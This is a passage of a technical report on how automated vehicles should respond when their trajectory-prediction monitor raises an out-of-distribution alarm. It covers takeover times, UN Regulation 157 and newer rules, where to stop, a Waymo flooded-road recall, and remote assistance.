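The response prevents 25 crashes and causes three, a net reduction of 22, or 0.11 per novel scene. Suppose it also slows the vehicle needlessly 60 times in 100 hours of ordinary traffic. At one novel event every 28 hours, as in the earlier false-alarm budget, that is about 17 needless slowdowns per event. The response prevents more harm than it causes only if fewer than about one in 150 of these slowdowns causes an equally serious crash. Simulated hours of ordinary traffic may contain too few such crashes to check this, so the developer should also count near misses with vehicles behind.

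The simulated traffic can make slowing down look more dangerous or safer than it is. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) replays recorded traffic in its tests so that only the ego vehicle's behaviour varies. Replay makes a slowdown look too dangerous because the cars behind don't react and may drive into the ego vehicle. Simulated drivers who always react promptly make it look too safe. The developer can vary these drivers' reaction times to see how much they affect the result.

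A simulator can also remove the abnormal driving that the test needs. *Apollo World* (2026) checks the predicted movements of simulated road users for problems such as collisions, leaving the road and stalling. When a movement fails a check, a simple planner tries to replace it. This makes ordinary traffic more realistic, but could keep the simulation from including a car that stalls in a live lane. Developers can switch the correction off.

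A vehicle that barely moves can score well if a test counts only crashes. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of highway work zones, therefore scores both safety and progress in its closed-loop tests. These tests run only in simulation because the traffic in its real recordings cannot respond to the ego vehicle. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures false rejections on runs without faults. Monitors that looked only one or two steps ahead reacted too late, and looking four steps ahead gave the best balance between intervening in time and avoiding needless interventions.

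The number of separate scenes matters too. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* includes a closed-loop test in which the vehicle brakes when a monitor predicts a collision, and it measures success by how much this lowers the collision rate. The test uses variations of only 14 scenes. Because frames from the same scene are correlated, the paper resamples whole scenes to estimate the uncertainty of its results.

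*Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) covers more scenes. Adding hand-written rules and a new trajectory decoder to an existing planner reduced the number of scenes with an incident from 103 to 45 out of 3,625. Repeating 1,198 scenes gave identical results, so runs can be compared scene by scene. But each scene lasts only 5 s, which is too short to show most effects of a longer gap or a lasting slowdown. On a separate test set, the improved system still had an incident every 2.28 km, which a car at 30 m/s covers in 76 s.

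## Handing over, asking for remote help or stopping

When driving more cautiously is not enough, the vehicle can pass control to the person in the driver's seat, ask for remote help or stop. The choice depends on the vehicle's automation level and how many seconds remain.

### Who has to act at each automation level

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most on highways today. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises constantly. At Level 3 the system drives alone in limited conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over.

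| Level | Who drives | Who acts when the predictor is no longer trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, with assistance | The driver, who should already be watching |
| 3 | The system, in limited conditions | The system, until the driver has taken over |
| 4 | The system, in limited conditions | The system, with advice from a remote assistant if there is time |

A takeover request is the signal for a Level 3 driver to resume driving. The minimal risk condition is the state the vehicle reaches if it cannot continue. BSI, the British standards body, defines it in *Minimal risk condition* as a "stable, stopped condition" that a driver or system reaches to reduce the risk of a collision.

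Under the SAE roles listed in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a Level 3 system issues a timely request for the driver to take over when it is about to leave its operational design domain or has a failure that affects driving. The driver then decides whether and how to reach a minimal risk condition. An OOD alarm fits neither trigger well, because an unfamiliar scene can lie inside the domain while every component works as designed. The manufacturer therefore has to decide in advance which alarms lead to a request.

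Only Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW had sold Level 3 cars by August 2025, according to *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025). The Mercedes system in the United States worked only in conditions such as heavy highway traffic at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). A car travels 178 m in 10 s at that speed, and 361 m at 130 km/h.

### How long drivers take to respond

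Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people to take back control of a simulated car at about 113 km/h when nothing urgent was happening. Responses took from about 2 s to about 26 s. The median was 4.6 s when drivers had no other task and 6.1 s when they had been reading.

Many experiments report shorter times. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, found an average take-over time of about 2.7 s. Drivers responded later when they had been holding a device or doing a visual task, and sooner when the situation was urgent. Because of this urgency effect, the average is a poor guide to how much warning drivers need, since people given only a few seconds either act within them or crash. Most studies also measure only the time to the driver's first steering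 or braking input, when the driver may not yet have noticed the car in the next lane.

Hua and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that about 7 s may be enough for a safe takeover, and that 10 s is often enough after an easy task. Sudden obstacles and absorbing tasks can require more time, and no threshold is generally accepted. They also report misuse that no reasonable warning time would cover, such as sleeping or leaving the driver's seat.

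### Whether a detector's warning comes early enough

Researchers working on OOD detection often assume that an alarm gives a human enough time to take control. The table shows whether this holds in scenes from earlier sections and three new ones, with 10 s allowed for the driver to take control. The detector is assumed to raise the alarm without delay, which makes a successful handover more likely.

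| Scene | Time between alarm and danger | Enough for a 10 s handover? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated crash, with the alarm from the gradient method | 1 s | No |
| Car cutting in, alarm when it starts to drift | 2.5 s | No |
| Stationary work vehicle 150 m ahead, at 130 km/h | 4.2 s, or 1.9 s before full braking must begin | No |
| Wrong-way driver 300 m ahead, both cars at 30 m/s | 5 s | No |
| Roadworks marked on the map 1 km ahead, at 30 m/s | 33 s | Usually |
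| Start of a long snowy stretch | Often minutes | Usually, if the vehicle can drive safely meanwhile |

The assumption fails for hazards that the vehicle first discovers with its own sensors. At 130 km/h, a vehicle travels 524 m before stopping if the driver takes over 10 s after the alarm and then brakes at 4 m/s². The simulated lorry in Hoel and colleagues' tests could sense only 200 m ahead. A better detector cannot solve this problem, because the hazard is still out of range when the alarm would have to sound.

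Handover works better for lasting conditions, which error monitoring can detect, and for hazards that a map or weather service reports in advance. But false alarms still limit its use. At the earlier example's rate of 43 false events an hour, the car would ask the driver to take over every 83 s, and few people would use such a car or keep responding promptly.

### UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, is the main international rule for Level 3 driving on motorways. It has been in force since 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty register. An amended version, in force since January 2023, allows speeds of up to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while bringing the car to a stop.

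The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. It distinguishes planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as road construction, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry. For a planned event, the system must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver does not respond. For an unplanned event it must do so on detection. The latest permitted escalation and the earliest normal stop, for a car that holds 130 km/h until it brakes, are as follows:

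| Time after the demand | What happens | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The system asks the driver to take over and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 s | It must have made the warning more insistent | 144 m |
| 10 s | It may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre | 361 m |
| 19 s | Braking at 4 m/s² has brought the car to a standstill | 524 m |

During the first 10 s after demanding that the driver take over, the system may slow the car, but may stop it only if the situation requires this. A system that has flagged its predictor as unreliable must therefore keep driving for at least 10 s unless the driver responds sooner. It needs one of the substitutes from the previous section, such as simple physical forecasts, in place before it sends the demand.

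The system can begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately only after a severe failure of the vehicle or the driving system. The manufacturer must declare which failures count as severe. The United Nations text compares a severe system failure to the loss of an essential component such as an electronic control unit, so an unfamiliar scene probably would not qualify if the predictor were still working.

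Separate provisions cover immediate danger. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any operating speed, without help from the driver. It must also carry out an emergency manoeuvre when it cannot avoid a collision by braking at less than 5 m/s². In the work-vehicle example, the braking needed to avoid a collision starts at 4.3 m/s² and passes 5 m/s² about half a second later. For an oncoming vehicle in its lane, the system only has to try to reduce the effects of a potential collision.

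The system must regard the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, have indicated availability within the last 30 s. This monitoring can detect a sleeping driver, but it does not show whether a driver who is awake knows what the surrounding traffic is doing.

A minimum risk manoeuvre is also hard to reverse. The system switches off once the car has stopped, and the driver can reactivate it only after restarting the car. A false alarm could therefore leave an unresponsive driver stranded on the motorway.

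### Rules that are not yet in force

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted broader rules for automated driving, which also cover vehicles without a driver. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and must show that their vehicles drive at least as safely as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also monitor the vehicles in use, which would give them a reason to log OOD alarms.

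The rules come in two forms. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that countries have to write the global technical regulation into their own law, while the parallel UN Regulation 185 lets a country recognise approvals granted elsewhere. Both distinguish between driving features that need a person ready to take over and features that do not. If that person fails to respond, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' term for a minimal risk condition.

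Regulation 185 was not in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It fails only if more than a fifth of the countries object. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January, but UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the June vote.

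The new rules leave the place of the stop largely to the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance under which a vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, for example in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the highway or in the nearest parking spot. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the reporting rules, points out that manufacturers need not report a completed stop in an unsafe location, and that the regulation does not define "unsafe location". A manufacturer could have few reportable failures while its vehicles regularly stop in dangerous places, so anyone evaluating a monitor should also ask for the stopping locations.

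China's new mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, is more specific. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, it requires Level 3 systems to aim for the roadside without obstructing traffic, or to stop in the lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The requirements for Level 4 systems are similar. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### In the lane, on the shoulder or at the next exit

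Stopping in the lane is the simplest manoeuvre, but it leaves the vehicle in the worst place. If the lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, 20 drivers a minute approach the stopped vehicle. At 30 m/s, a driver who reacts after 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop, so a crash can be unavoidable if a bend or a lorry hides the stopped vehicle until the driver is closer than that.

Many stretches of British motorway have no permanent hard shoulder, and their collision records provide some evidence on the risk of stopping. The Department for Transport's *Smart Motorway Safety: Evidence Stocktake and Action Plan* (2020) found that moving vehicles hit stopped ones more often on these stretches than on motorways with a hard shoulder. Collisions between moving vehicles were less common there, so the finding does not show that these roads are more dangerous overall. Stopping on a hard shoulder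 is also risky, and British road authorities have said that about one in 12 motorway deaths happens there. These figures come mostly from human drivers, who may get out of the car and may stop in different places than an automated vehicle would.

A stopped automated lorry is a more dangerous obstacle than a stopped car because a car that hits it from behind can slide partly underneath. This happened in 23 of 40 crashes in which a car hit the back of a lorry or its trailer, according to a Dutch analysis summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The summary does not separate stopped lorries from moving ones, but a driver who fails to notice a stopped lorry would face the same danger.

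Reaching the shoulder requires at least one lane change, which is difficult without a trusted predictor. Regulation 157 offers a way to check the gap without learned forecasts. If the system detects no vehicle on the shoulder, it must assume that one is approaching from just beyond its rear sensor range. It assumes that this vehicle is travelling at 80 km/h or 40 km/h faster than the automated vehicle, whichever is lower, and checks how hard its driver would have to brake. This fixed assumption remains usable in an unfamiliar scene, though the check would fail if a vehicle were travelling faster than assumed.

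Leaving at the next exit avoids a stop on the motorway but requires driving for longer. If the exit is 5 km away, the trip takes 200 s at 25 m/s. If the alternative is to wait on the shoulder for 20 minutes, driving to the exit is safer unless its risk per second is more than six times that of waiting. This comparison ignores the risks of the ramp and the stopping manoeuvre.

A vehicle with working sensors, simple forecasts and a clear lane ahead should usually continue to the exit. If it cannot reliably measure the distance to other vehicles, it should stop sooner, on the shoulder if it can still check the route there. It should stop in its lane only as a last resort, unless it is in a queue that is already stationary or the road ahead is blocked.

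### The flooded-road recall

A vehicle can detect a hazard correctly and still respond too weakly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, it detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The stated defect was that on higher-speed roads the vehicle "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable.

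The detection was a success by the measures in the section on scoring, since the vehicle recognised the hazard before entering it. The defect was the weak response, which a test that counted only alarms would have missed. The report gives no cause for it. One possible reason is that a needless stop is more dangerous on a fast road, so a developer may demand more certainty before letting the vehicle stop.

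A vehicle can avoid choosing between a light slowdown and an immediate stop by limiting its speed according to the distance left. If the water is $x$ metres ahead, the vehicle brakes at $a$ and it should stop $m$ metres short, its speed must satisfy

$$v\le\sqrt{2a(x-m)}$$

With braking at 4 m/s² and a margin of 10 m, the maximum speed is 97 km/h at a distance of 100 m, 64 km/h at 50 m and 32 km/h at 20 m. This gives the vehicle time to look again as it approaches, and it stops unless it can establish that the lane is passable. A vehicle travelling at 64 km/h (40 mph) would not have to brake until it was 50 m away, though braking earlier would give drivers behind more warning.

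As an interim remedy, on the day of the incident Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its vehicles from driving at times and in places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required an amended report and noted that the final remedy was still under development.

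Restricting where the vehicles drive works without a perfect detector, and a developer can apply the restriction to a whole fleet within hours. The restriction does not help with a flood that the weather data do not predict, or with a stopped car, which can appear on any motorway.

### Remote assistance and California's rules

A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or approves a proposed route, while the vehicle's own software keeps driving. A remote driver steers and brakes from a distance. At highway speed, neither can be the main protection against a sudden hazard. If an assistant needs 10 s to open the video, understand the scene and answer, a vehicle at 30 m/s travels 300 m in that time. A remote driver who is already watching avoids part of that wait, but a connection delay of 0.3 s adds 9 m to the distance travelled before every reaction, and the connection can fail.

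Remote assistance is useful when the vehicle has slowed or stopped, or is still far from the problem. An assistant can confirm that cones mark a closure, suggest an exit or send a recovery crew. Waymo's remedy for construction zones combined more remote assistance with lower speeds, which give an assistant more time.

In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each with 43 false events an hour, remote assistants would receive 43,000 calls an hour. At 30 s per call, that would occupy about 360 people continuously. If each vehicle had one false event every seven hours, one or two people could handle the average load. But a snowstorm would trigger many calls at once, so every vehicle needs a safe response for when nobody answers.

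California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced training, permit and driving licence requirements for remote drivers and assistants. Some provisions took effect immediately, and the department set later dates for others. The California State Assembly's background paper, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), calls the changes the most significant since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

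Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 s and must direct their vehicles to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. These deadlines help police and fire crews manage an incident and are not response times for a vehicle in danger. A vehicle at 30 m/s covers 900 m in 30 s and 3.6 km in two minutes, so meeting the deadlines does not show that a remote assistant can prevent a collision.

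Companies must also report system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. Those reports could show that a monitor stops vehicles too often, especially if the company records which alarm came before each event.

### From alarm to response

In the table, the vehicle always acts first and involves a person only when there is time. The Level 3 column assumes a system approved under Regulation 157.

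| Alarm | What the vehicle does first | Next step at Level 3 | Next step at Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief rise in the OOD score, no measured hazard | Lengthens the gap and postpones optional lane changes | Continue if the score falls | Continue if the score falls |
| Another car drives abnormally | Leaves it more room, and keeps its forecast if that matches its motion | Continue once it has passed | Continue once it has passed |
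| Forecast errors stay high, as in snow | Switches to simple forecasts and slows with the traffic | Request a takeover; stop if the driver does not respond | Leave at the next exit |
| Unfamiliar layout or possible closure ahead | Slows enough to stop within the visibly open road | Request a takeover | Exit before the closure, or stop and ask an assistant |
| Stationary vehicle in the lane | Brakes, or changes lanes after checking the gap | Request a takeover if the lane stays blocked | Ask an assistant if the lane stays blocked |
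| Possibly impassable surface, such as a flood | Slows so that it can stop before the hazard | Request a takeover, but stop in time regardless | Stop before it and ask an assistant |
| Predictor stops producing forecasts | Switches to the last verified escape plan | Request a takeover; stop at once only for a declared severe failure | Stop on the shoulder if reachable, otherwise in the lane |
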